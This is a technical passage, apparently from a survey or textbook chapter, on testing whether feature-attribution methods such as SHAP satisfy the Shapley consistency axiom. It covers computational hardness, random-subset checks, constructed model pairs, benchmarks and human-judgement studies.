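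Many real models are easier to check than the worst case. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) concerns models that predict whether the ground will spread sideways in an earthquake. One specification requires that stronger shaking never lower the model's score. Checking this for a whole 100-tree ensemble took a solver 480 seconds. Checking the trees one at a time took less than a second each, and if every tree is monotone, so is their sum.

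This suggests a practical check for boosted trees. If an update only adds trees to a model, d depends only on the new trees. If each new tree outputs at least as much when feature i has its value in x as when it has any other value, whatever the other features are, then the premise holds for every subset under the marginal value function. A failed check is inconclusive, because an increase in one tree may offset a decrease in another.

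For neural networks, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, bound a feature's marginal contributions over whole blocks of subsets. A block consists of all the subsets that include certain features and exclude certain others. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with one block that contains every subset.
2. Use the network's weights to compute a lower and an upper bound on the marginal contributions in the block.
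3. If the bounds differ, choose another feature and split the block into the subsets with it and the subsets without it.
4. Multiply each block's bounds by its total Shapley weight, for which there is a simple formula, and add up the results to bound the Shapley value.

For an image classifier with 64 image patches as features and a baseline of zeros, this method produced exact Shapley values in 34 seconds, although there are 2^64 subsets. The value function happened to be constant across many of them. On tabular data with 100 background samples, the method computed exact values for up to 25 features, which took about five minutes. Plain enumeration was faster up to 20 features but ran out of memory beyond that. With 60 features, the method got within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds but didn't get within 1% in ten minutes. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, it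 found no tight bounds.

Boetius and colleagues use their bounds to compute Shapley values. The same bounds could test the premise if we applied them to the difference d and stopped splitting a block once its lower bound reached zero. This test would need less precision than computing a Shapley value because only the sign of d matters, but it could still take exponentially many blocks.

### Computing Shapley values is a different problem

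Lundberg and colleagues also mention that computing Shapley values is NP-hard in general, but this is not why consistency is hard to test. A Shapley value is an average over subsets, whereas the premise of consistency is a condition on every subset, and an average can be easy to compute even when the lowest value is hard to find.

Sums of decision trees are an example. Take a formula made of m clauses with three variables each, and consider the model

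$$f'(z, t) = t \times \bigl[(m - 1) - (\text{number of clauses that } z \text{ satisfies})\bigr].$$

We can build this model from one small tree per clause and one more for the constant, so Independent Tree SHAP computes its Shapley values quickly. We compare it with a model that always outputs 0, again using an input of ones and a baseline of zeros. The contribution of t is negative only for an assignment that satisfies all m clauses. Checking the premise therefore means deciding whether the formula has a solution, even though both models' Shapley values are easy to compute.

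For two single trees and a single baseline, both problems are easy. Each inequality depends only on which leaf each of four evaluations reaches, so if each tree has L leaves, there are at most L⁴ combinations to check, regardless of the number of features.

How hard Shapley values are to compute depends on the model, the value function and the data. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) prove that, for independent features, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to polynomial factors. Computing the average is no harder than computing the Shapley values because, by local accuracy, the average output equals the prediction minus the sum of the attributions.

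The other direction uses a neat trick. Suppose that all features are yes/no and equal 1 in the input. Raise each feature's probability of being 1 from p to (p + z)/(1 + z), and let E_z[f] be the new average output. If V_k is the sum of v(S) over all subsets with k features, then

$$(1+z)^M\, E_z[f] = \sum_{k=0}^{M} V_k\, z^k.$$

For model A, which outputs 80 when both symptoms are present, the left side is 80(1/2 + z)² = 20 + 80z + 80z². These coefficients match v, which is 20 with nothing known, 40 for each symptom alone (80 in total) and 80 for both. In general, computing the average for M + 1 values of z gives enough equations to solve for every V_k. Shapley weights depend only on subset size, so doing this once with feature i fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0 is enough to find its Shapley value.

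Average outputs are easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees, so Shapley values are easy to compute for these models too. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that both computations are #P-hard for logistic regression on the probability scale and for neural networks with sigmoid activations. This means they are at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

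Correlated features make the conditional value function much harder to compute. Computing conditional Shapley values is NP-hard even for a model that just outputs one of its features, if all the other features depend on that one. When the data distribution is the training set, the problem is #P-hard for decision trees. Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that no one can fix Tree SHAP to compute true conditional values in polynomial time, assuming the usual conjectures in complexity theory. The path-dependent version is fast because its walk down the tree computes a different value function.

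*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* extends the comparison to other value functions. The table combines its results with those of Van den Broeck and colleagues for the case where a dataset defines the background distribution.

| Model | Marginal value function | Conditional value function |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees | polynomial time | hard |
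| Tree ensembles that classify by voting | hard | hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid activations | hard | hard |

For the models in the first row, marginal values are easy to compute even if the background comes from a hidden Markov model, which can represent many kinds of correlation. For the other two, the problem isn't easy even with a single baseline.

Some restricted versions of the hard models are tractable. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) gives a polynomial algorithm for voting ensembles with a fixed number of trees. The algorithm goes through every way of choosing one path from each tree, so it is practical for three trees but not for a hundred. Marzouk and Bassan show in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) that computing Shapley values is tractable for binarized neural networks of fixed width but can remain hard when only the depth is fixed.

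Approximating Shapley values can be hard too. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, study classifiers that accept an input if it meets at least one condition on a list. Under standard assumptions, no efficient randomised algorithm can estimate every Shapley value to within a small percentage, even when each condition requires only one or two features to be present. Deciding which of two features has the larger Shapley value is also hard.

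This is consistent with the earlier sampling bounds. Hoeffding's inequality limits the absolute error, so taking a hundred times as many samples cuts the error bound to a tenth. Arenas and colleagues require the error to be small relative to the Shapley value itself, which may be extremely close to zero. Two features' Shapley values may also be too close for any practical number of samples to separate.

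The proof that Shapley values are consistent still holds, but these results limit where an exact guarantee is computationally feasible. For a large sigmoid network, users will usually have to settle for the infinite-sample guarantee.

### Checking random subsets

The test of the premise that takes the least computation is to check a random sample of subsets. If a share ε of them break the premise, then k independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − ε)^k, which falls below 5% when k is about 3/ε. If 1% of subsets break the premise, 300 draws are enough. If only one subset out of 2^29 does, the formula gives 1.6 billion draws, three times the number of subsets.

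With 30 features, a subset drawn uniformly at random almost always includes about half of the features other than i, and only about one draw in 3,700 has five features or fewer. Drawing a random order and taking the features that come before i works better, because it makes every subset size equally likely. The empty subset then comes up once in 30 draws on average, so 90 draws will probably catch an exception at the empty subset.

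Drawing subsets this way also lets us estimate a limit on how far the Shapley value can have fallen. Suppose the premise fails for a share ε of the orders, and that i's contribution falls by at most D when it does. Then i's Shapley value can fall by at most εD. For example, if a model's output always lies between 0 and 100, no contribution can fall by more than 200. After 3,000 draws without an exception, we can be 95% confident that ε is at most 0.1%, and therefore that the Shapley value fell by at most 0.2.

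If a method reports a drop of 5 for that feature, it almost certainly isn't computing the Shapley value accurately, but it could still be consistent. A fixed-order rule puts all its weight on one subset, and if that subset is the exception, the rule can report a large drop without violating the axiom.

Researchers in property testing make the same compromise. A property tester must distinguish functions that have a property from functions that are far from having it, but may give either answer for functions in between. A yes/no function of n yes/no variables is ε-far from monotone if at least a fraction ε of its 2^n values would have to change to make it monotone. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) $n^{1/2}$ queries*, prove that the number of queries needed to test monotonicity must grow almost as fast as √n, which nearly matches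 the best known tester.

Our problem is easier because we know which feature to check. Consider a function that outputs 1 when a certain one of its n variables is 0, and 0 otherwise. It is as far from monotone as a function can be, but if we don't know which variable matters, only one in n comparisons between neighbouring inputs will reveal the violation. When we test the premise for a given feature, every comparison changes that feature, so 3/ε draws are enough however many features there are. Like a property tester, this test can miss rare exceptions.

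### Pairs that satisfy the premise by construction

Instead of checking whether the premise holds for a given pair of models, we can build a pair for which we know that it does. Take any model f and add a term that depends only on feature i, so that f′(x) = f(x) + g(x_i). Under the marginal value function, each of i's marginal contributions changes by the same amount:

$$g(x_i) - E[g(X_i)].$$

If g(x_i) is at least the average of g, none of feature i's contributions falls. The other features' contributions don't change. A consistent method must therefore not lower i's attribution and must leave every other attribution unchanged. One pair of models is enough to test all M features without enumerating subsets.

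This can fail with the conditional value function. Suppose g is just blood pressure, the patient's is 150, and the average is 120 overall but 160 for people of the patient's age. The contribution of blood pressure then rises by 30 when nothing else is known but falls by 10 when age is known, so the premise fails. We can repair this half of the test by choosing a g that reaches its highest possible value at x_i, because no conditional average can exceed that value. The other half can't be repaired in general, because age helps to predict blood pressure and so age's own contributions change too.

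A test that uses a term in one feature also fails to detect many inconsistent methods. Tests that use two other kinds of term detect some of them, again under the marginal value function or a single baseline.

| Term added to the model | What a consistent method must do | Can expose | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends only on feature i, and g(x_i) is at least average | not lower i, and leave the rest alone | percentages, rescaled Causal SHAP values | Integrated Gradients, Kernel SHAP with shared subsets |
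| Depends on several features but not on i | leave i alone | Kernel SHAP with shared subsets, LIME with cosine distance | Integrated Gradients |
| Zero at every mixture of input and baseline | leave every feature alone | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | Kernel SHAP with shared subsets |

In the first row, adding 0.1x₁ to the model x₁ + x₂ in the Causal SHAP example lowers feature 2's final value from 0.5 to 0.49, although feature 2's contributions stay the same. Kernel SHAP passes because it handles terms without interactions exactly, provided it has sampled enough subsets to determine the regression.

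For the third row, we can use the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), and add x₁x₂(1 − x₂) to any model. This term is zero at all four mixtures of the input and baseline, so the value function doesn't change. But the term raises feature 1's Integrated Gradients attribution by 1/6 and lowers feature 2's by 1/6. This row applies only to a single baseline.

How we build the second model can matter as much as what it computes. Model B is model A plus 10 whenever Cough is present, so the fever-and-cough example belongs in the first row. Saabas values fail on this example because model B's tree tests Cough first. If we had kept model A's tree and added a second tree for the extra 10 points, Cough's Saabas value would have risen from 40 to 45, Fever's would have stayed at 20, and the method would have passed. When a method depends on a model's structure, we should therefore test it on the same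 function built in several ways.

### Comparison with exact Shapley values

One can also compare a method's output with brute-force Shapley values on small models, as Lundberg and colleagues did for Tree SHAP. This is a good way to find bugs in code meant to compute Shapley values.

By Young's theorem, a mismatch for other methods implies inconsistency only if the method is locally accurate and symmetric. Even then, we don't know which pair of models violates the axiom.

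Results on small or convenient models may not carry over to others. Until recently, getting exact values for many features required tree models. Boetius and colleagues used their exact values to compare sampling methods on neural networks with larger numbers of features. Leverage SHAP again beat Kernel SHAP. Tree MSR, which had the lowest error on most of the datasets in Witter and colleagues' earlier comparison, did well on some datasets and badly on others. This supports the suspicion that the random forests in the earlier comparison gave it an advantage.

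### The Shapley distance

The tests so far need either two models or the exact Shapley values. Aguiar, Pongou and Tondji (2017), in *A Non-Parametric Approach to Testing the Axioms of the Shapley Value*, try to test each axiom separately, using only a single game and a single list of payments. They had wages in mind, and an economist can rarely observe the same workers under two different technologies.

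Their Shapley distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the payments and the Shapley values. They go from one to the other in three steps:

1. Give interchangeable players the average of their payments. The size of this change measures the violation of symmetry.
2. Divide any output that nobody received equally among the players. This measures the violation of efficiency, or local accuracy.
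3. Replace the result with the Shapley values. This measures the violation of marginality, their term for consistency.

The three changes are at right angles to each other, so their squared lengths add up to the squared distance.

Saabas values show why we should be careful with these labels. In model A, Fever gets 20 and Cough gets 40. The symptoms are interchangeable, and averaging their values gives 30 each, which is the Shapley value, so the whole squared distance of 200 counts as a violation of symmetry. In model B, Fever gets 40 and Cough gets 25, compared with Shapley values of 30 and 35. The symptoms are not interchangeable in this model and the total is correct, so the whole squared distance, again 200, counts as a violation of marginality.

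But Model B alone can't show that the method is inconsistent, because a consistent fixed-order rule that always adds Cough first also gives 40 and 25. To account for this kind of problem, Aguiar and colleagues report a violation only if the third part exceeds a threshold, which is meant to be the largest value a consistent rule could produce.

But their definition sets the threshold to zero whenever the first two parts are zero, as they are in model B. Their theorem would then wrongly imply that the fixed-order rule violates marginality. We can draw that conclusion only if we know that the rule is symmetric in every game, which we can't learn from one game.

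Aguiar and colleagues also show that a rule violates marginality if, in even a single game, it pays a positive amount to a null player, who never changes the value of any group. They assume that payments are never negative and never add up to more than the total output, so everyone must receive nothing in a game where every group is worth nothing. A null player's marginal contributions in any other game are the same as in that one, so a rule that satisfies marginality must pay that player nothing there too.

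This gives us a test for attribution methods that takes very little compute. We add a column of random numbers that the model doesn't use, and compute the column's attribution under the marginal value function. If the method gives every feature zero for a constant model, as most do, then any non-zero attribution for the unused column is a violation. The constant model is the second model of the pair, and we know the premise holds because the tested model doesn't use the column.

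The full Shapley distance is much less practical because it requires computing the Shapley values and comparing players' contributions across all subsets to find which players are interchangeable. It also assumes that adding a player never lowers a group's value, but features often lower a model's output and receive negative attributions. Aguiar and colleagues also point out that failing to reject an axiom for the observed games does not establish how a rule behaves in other games.

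### When a finite test can complete a proof

A single pair of models can refute a consistency guarantee, as long as we can show that the premise holds for that pair. Establishing one takes a proof, however many tests pass, because the guarantee also covers every pair we haven't tried.

A proof can sometimes reduce the problem to a finite number of tests, though. Suppose we know that a method is linear in v, as Kernel SHAP is when we fix its sampled subsets. For each subset T of the features, run the method on a value function that is 1 for T and 0 for every other subset, and let c_T be feature i's attribution. By the non-negative-weights criterion, the method is consistent for feature i exactly when

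$$c_{S \cup \{i\}} = -c_S \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}.$$

With ten features, 1,024 runs are enough to determine whether a method is consistent for every feature and every possible pair of value functions. In the earlier example where Kernel SHAP sampled only {1} and {2}, feature 3 gets 1 when T is {1, 2, 3} and 0 when T is {1, 2}. A consistent method that gave 1 in the first case would give −1 in the second. A ten-feature test result holds only for those features and that fixed sample of subsets, and the number of runs doubles with each extra feature. It also requires a proof that the method is linear, since 1,024 runs of a nonlinear method would leave almost every pair of models untested.

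## Benchmarks and experiments with people

Most benchmarks score an attribution method on one model at a time, but the consistency axiom compares two models. A method can therefore do well on a benchmark without being consistent. Most experiments that compare attributions with people's judgements have the same limitation.

### The 2019 benchmark

Lundberg and colleagues graded consistency in a benchmark of eight explanation methods and three types of tree model: single decision trees, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. The main dataset is the kidney-disease data, and the other two are simulations with 60 features each. The features are independent in one simulation and form tightly correlated groups in the other.

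Three of the 21 metrics are runtime, local accuracy and consistency. The other 18 measure the effect of hiding some of the features from the model. They combine two ways of using a ranking (keep the top features or remove them), three ways of ranking (by most positive, most negative or largest absolute attribution) and three ways of hiding a feature. The benchmark can replace a hidden feature with its mean, with values from random training samples, or with a value imputed from its correlations with other features.

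For example, the "keep positive" metric keeps the features with the most positive attributions and hides the rest. It does this for eleven fractions of the features and plots the model's output against the fraction kept. The score is the area under this curve, averaged over 100 predictions from each of ten trained models. A high score means the method found the features that raise the output most. When the ranking uses absolute attributions, the metric measures the model's accuracy instead of its output.

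The team measured local accuracy too. They took the typical gap between the model's output and the sum of the attributions (including the base value), and divided it by the typical size of the output:

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{E\bigl[(f(x) - \sum_i \phi_i)^2\bigr]}}{\sqrt{E[f(x)^2]}}.$$

A method scores 1 if σ is below 10⁻⁶, 0.90 if it is below 1%, 0.75 if it is below 5%, and so on down to 0.10 for anything below 70%.

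The consistency score, by contrast, came from theory and did not depend on any experimental results, because testing consistency directly would have required searching too many subsets.

To combine the metrics, the team rescaled each one so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0, then sorted the methods by overall performance. Rescaling can exaggerate small differences. If one method scored 1 for local accuracy and all the others 0.90, the rescaled scores would be 1 and 0, even though 0.90 means an error of less than 1%.

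Consistency has little influence on the overall ranking, which is based on an average of 21 metrics. After rescaling, a method with an exact guarantee scores 1 on consistency and a method with no guarantee scores 0, a difference of 1/21, or about 0.05, in the average. A method without a guarantee can make up that difference by scoring about 0.06 higher, on average, on the 18 hiding metrics. TreeExplainer's first place mainly reflects its scores on those 18 metrics.

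The journal version, *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues), compares ten methods on 15 metrics. It drops the six metrics that use imputation, which the earlier version had warned would encourage methods to credit correlated features. Twelve of the 15 metrics still work by hiding features.

### Why hiding features doesn't test consistency

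The hiding metrics do detect some mistakes. In model B, Cough adds 10 points on its own. For the patient with both symptoms, the Shapley value ranks Cough first, and keeping only Cough gives an expected output of 50. Saabas values rank Fever first, and keeping only Fever gives 45. The "keep positive" metric therefore correctly scores Saabas values lower.

But these metrics use only the order and signs of the attributions. If we divide each prediction's Shapley values by the sum of their absolute values, we get percentages, which are inconsistent, as we saw earlier. The order and signs don't change, though, so all 18 scores stay the same.

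Two consistent rules can also get different scores. In the earlier example with Fever, Cough and Age, the Shapley value ranks Cough above Age and leave-one-out does the reverse. If hidden features take their baseline values, the output changes as follows.

| Rule | Ranking | Output when keeping 0, 1, 2, 3 features | Output when removing 0, 1, 2, 3 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | Fever, Cough, Age | 0, 10, 40, 60 | 60, 30, 0, 0 |
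| Leave-one-out | Fever, Age, Cough | 0, 10, 50, 60 | 60, 30, 20, 0 |

Leave-one-out is better at finding features to keep, because Fever and Age together give a higher output than Fever and Cough. The Shapley value is better at finding features to remove. Neither result is relevant to consistency, which both rules satisfy.

Lundberg and colleagues also tested how well importance scores work for selecting features. They simulated 1,000 datasets with 200 features, only some of which affected the outcome, and checked how many of those features ranked at the top under each score. Scores based on SHAP values beat gain and permutation importance, both for single trees and for ensembles of ten. The team suggested that SHAP may have beaten gain because it guarantees consistency.

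The experiment doesn't isolate consistency, though. One of the winning scores was the mean absolute SHAP value, which can fall even when a feature explains as much variance as before. Permutation importance lost, although it satisfies the dataset-wide version of the axiom under some conditions. The team's explanation was that SHAP accounts better for interactions between many features.

### What the theory supports for each method

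SHAP's benchmark setup script, *experiments.py*, lists ten methods for tree models. For each method, the table gives the strongest guarantee that the proofs and counterexamples in earlier sections support.

| Method | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Tree SHAP with 200 background samples | exact |
| Path-dependent Tree SHAP | exact, but for a value function that depends on the tree's structure |
| Kernel SHAP, 1,000 samples | infinite-sample |
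| IME, 1,000 samples | infinite-sample |
| LIME | none in general |
| MAPLE | none |
| Saabas values | none |
| Gain | none |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | none |
| Random numbers | none |

Unlike Tree SHAP, the mean absolute SHAP value violates the axiom when it is used to explain individual predictions, as it is in the benchmark, even though it is computed from exact SHAP values. In the earlier pair of one-feature models, the output for one input rises from 1 to 2. The feature's marginal contribution for that input also rises from 1 to 2, but its mean absolute SHAP value falls from 1 to 0.5.

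Like the sampling methods, LIME and MAPLE fit linear models to a set of data points, but more points don't make them converge to Shapley values in general. MAPLE estimates the model's slope near the input, as Lundberg and colleagues note when they explain its poor scores. Slopes can violate the axiom. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the models x₁x₂³ and x₁x₂ have the same value function, but the slope in x₂ is 3 in the first and 1 in the second.

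The guarantees at the top of the table are also each for a different value function. Kernel SHAP replaces unknown features with their means in this benchmark, one version of Tree SHAP averages over 200 background samples, and the other uses the coverage counts stored in the tree. So two methods could both satisfy consistency and still disagree about which features matter.

### Later test suites

A newer benchmark in the SHAP package's documentation, *Benchmark XGBoost explanations*, scores methods by explanation error, compute time and the curves they produce when features are kept or removed. All the scores concern a single model of reported income, so they can't test the consistency axiom.

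Compare-xAI, a suite of small functional tests, comes closer to testing consistency because it uses both fever-and-cough models. One test checks that a method gives the two symptoms equal credit in model A, and another checks that it gives Cough more credit than Fever in model B. Saabas values fail the second test. Any method that is both consistent and symmetric must pass it, because Cough dominates Fever in model B.

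However, neither test compares a feature's attribution in one model with its attribution in the other. The inconsistent percentages pass both tests, with a 50–50 split in model A and about 54–46 in favour of Cough in model B. Checking that Cough's attribution does not fall from model A to model B, and that Fever's stays the same, would reveal the inconsistency. These two checks would require almost no extra computation, because we already know that the premise holds for this pair.

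*XAI-Units* (Jun Rui Lee and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach, with tests for particular kinds of model behaviour, including feature interactions, cancellations and discontinuous outputs. Such tests could also supply pairs of models for checking consistency, such as one model with an interaction between two features and one without it.

Several other evaluations use "consistency" to mean something else. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) introduced an "explanation consistency framework" and used it to compare SHAP with LIME. Its axioms describe how explanations of the same model should compare across inputs. The first requires identical inputs to get identical explanations, and another, stability, requires similar inputs to get similar explanations.

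On the framework's regression dataset, SHAP satisfied the first axiom for every explanation. Its rank correlation for stability reached 0.89, out of a possible 1, and it beat LIME overall. But any method without random sampling satisfies the first axiom, including Saabas values, which violate the SHAP axiom.

Shapash, a Python library for explaining models, and *Explainability in action*, a study of explanations for healthcare models, both use "consistency" to mean agreement between methods. The example in Shapash's *Building confidence on explainability methods* compares Tree SHAP, Kernel SHAP and a sampling method on the same classifier. It gives Tree SHAP no background data, so Tree SHAP uses the coverage counts in the trees, while the other two methods use ten cluster centres as their background. The methods could therefore disagree even if each computed its own Shapley values exactly.

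### Asking people to divide the credit

In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues ran a user study with 34 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They showed participants the tree for model A and described its output as the risk of a disease. For a person with both a fever and a cough, the risk rose from 20 to 80. Participants divided the 60-point increase between the two symptoms as they saw fit.

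People most often split the points equally, as the Shapley value does. A smaller group gave more to Fever, which the tree tests first. Fewer still gave more to Cough, as Saabas values do.

These answers support symmetry, but they don't distinguish the Shapley value from equal division, which is inconsistent. Both methods give each symptom 30 points in model A. Asking the same people about model B would have distinguished them, because the Shapley value gives Fever 30 of the 65 points and Cough 35, while equal division gives each 32.5.

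In the 2019 study, Lundberg and colleagues asked 33 English-speaking people in the United States to divide a "sickness score" among fever, cough and headache. Each of the four models added 2 points for a fever and 2 for a cough, and three of them added another 6 points for certain combinations. None used headache. The paper's description of the OR model gives the rule for XOR, apparently by mistake, so the table uses the standard meanings of OR and XOR. The table's Shapley values use a baseline with no symptoms.

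| Model | When it adds 6 points | Score with cough only | Score with fever and cough | Shapley values with both (fever, cough, headache) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUM | never | 2 | 4 | 2, 2, 0 |
| AND | both symptoms present | 2 | 10 | 5, 5, 0 |
| OR | at least one present | 8 | 10 | 5, 5, 0 |
| XOR | exactly one present | 8 | 4 | 2, 2, 0 |

For each model, participants judged three patients with a headache: one with neither fever nor cough, one with a cough but no fever, and one with both. The team took the most popular answer in each of the twelve cases as the consensus and summed the absolute differences between it and each method's attributions. Methods based on Shapley values matched the consensus almost perfectly in all twelve cases. Saabas values differed from it substantially in several of the cases with interactions.

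People could match the Shapley value in all twelve cases simply by giving the unused headache nothing and splitting the score equally between the symptoms that mattered. In four cases the score is zero, so there is nothing to divide. In another four, only the cough raises the score, and in the remaining four, fever and cough are interchangeable. The Banzhaf value also matches the Shapley value in every case, because only two features affect each model.

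The team compared the answers for each model with that model's Shapley values, and did not set out in either study to test consistency across a change of model. But the 2019 participants judged all four models, and some pairs satisfy the axiom's premise. For example, when the model changes from SUM to AND, each symptom still contributes 2 points when added first, and its contribution when added second rises from 2 to 8. The consensus credit for each symptom rises from 2 to 5, as the axiom requires.

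That comparison is only weak evidence that people's judgements are consistent. The score also rises from 4 to 10, so dividing it equally between the two symptoms passes too. The most popular answers can satisfy the axiom even if many participants violated it.

### Dividing rewards between people

d'Eon and Larson (*Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, 2020) and de Clippel and Rozen (*Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, 2022) asked participants to divide a group's reward among its members, based on what different subgroups could earn. In both studies, people broke the null-player rule by giving something to members who added nothing to any subgroup.

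The argument from Aguiar and colleagues described earlier implies that breaking this rule also breaks consistency, as long as people would give everyone nothing when there is no reward to divide.

de Clippel and Rozen describe people's choices, roughly, as a compromise between the Shapley value and an equal split. We can see what this implies for monotonicity by applying a halfway compromise to the fever-and-cough models. In model B, Fever gets 31.25, halfway between 30 and 32.5. In model A, it gets 30. A change from model B to model A therefore lowers Fever's credit even though its marginal contributions stay the same, which violates the axiom.

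The compromise satisfies a weaker kind of monotonicity. If none of a player's marginal contributions falls and the total reward doesn't fall, neither part of the compromise falls. An experiment in which a player becomes more productive and the group earns more could therefore make people's choices look consistent. An experiment can expose the violation only if the total falls while the player's own contributions stay the same or rise.

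In the 2019 sickness-score study, the most popular answers gave no credit to headache, the unused symptom, whereas people dividing rewards gave something to unproductive group members. This may be because people feel that someone deserves a share just for belonging to the group, a reason that doesn't apply to symptoms. The reward experiments are therefore a poor reason to reject consistency for feature attribution, where giving credit to an unused feature would misrepresent the model.
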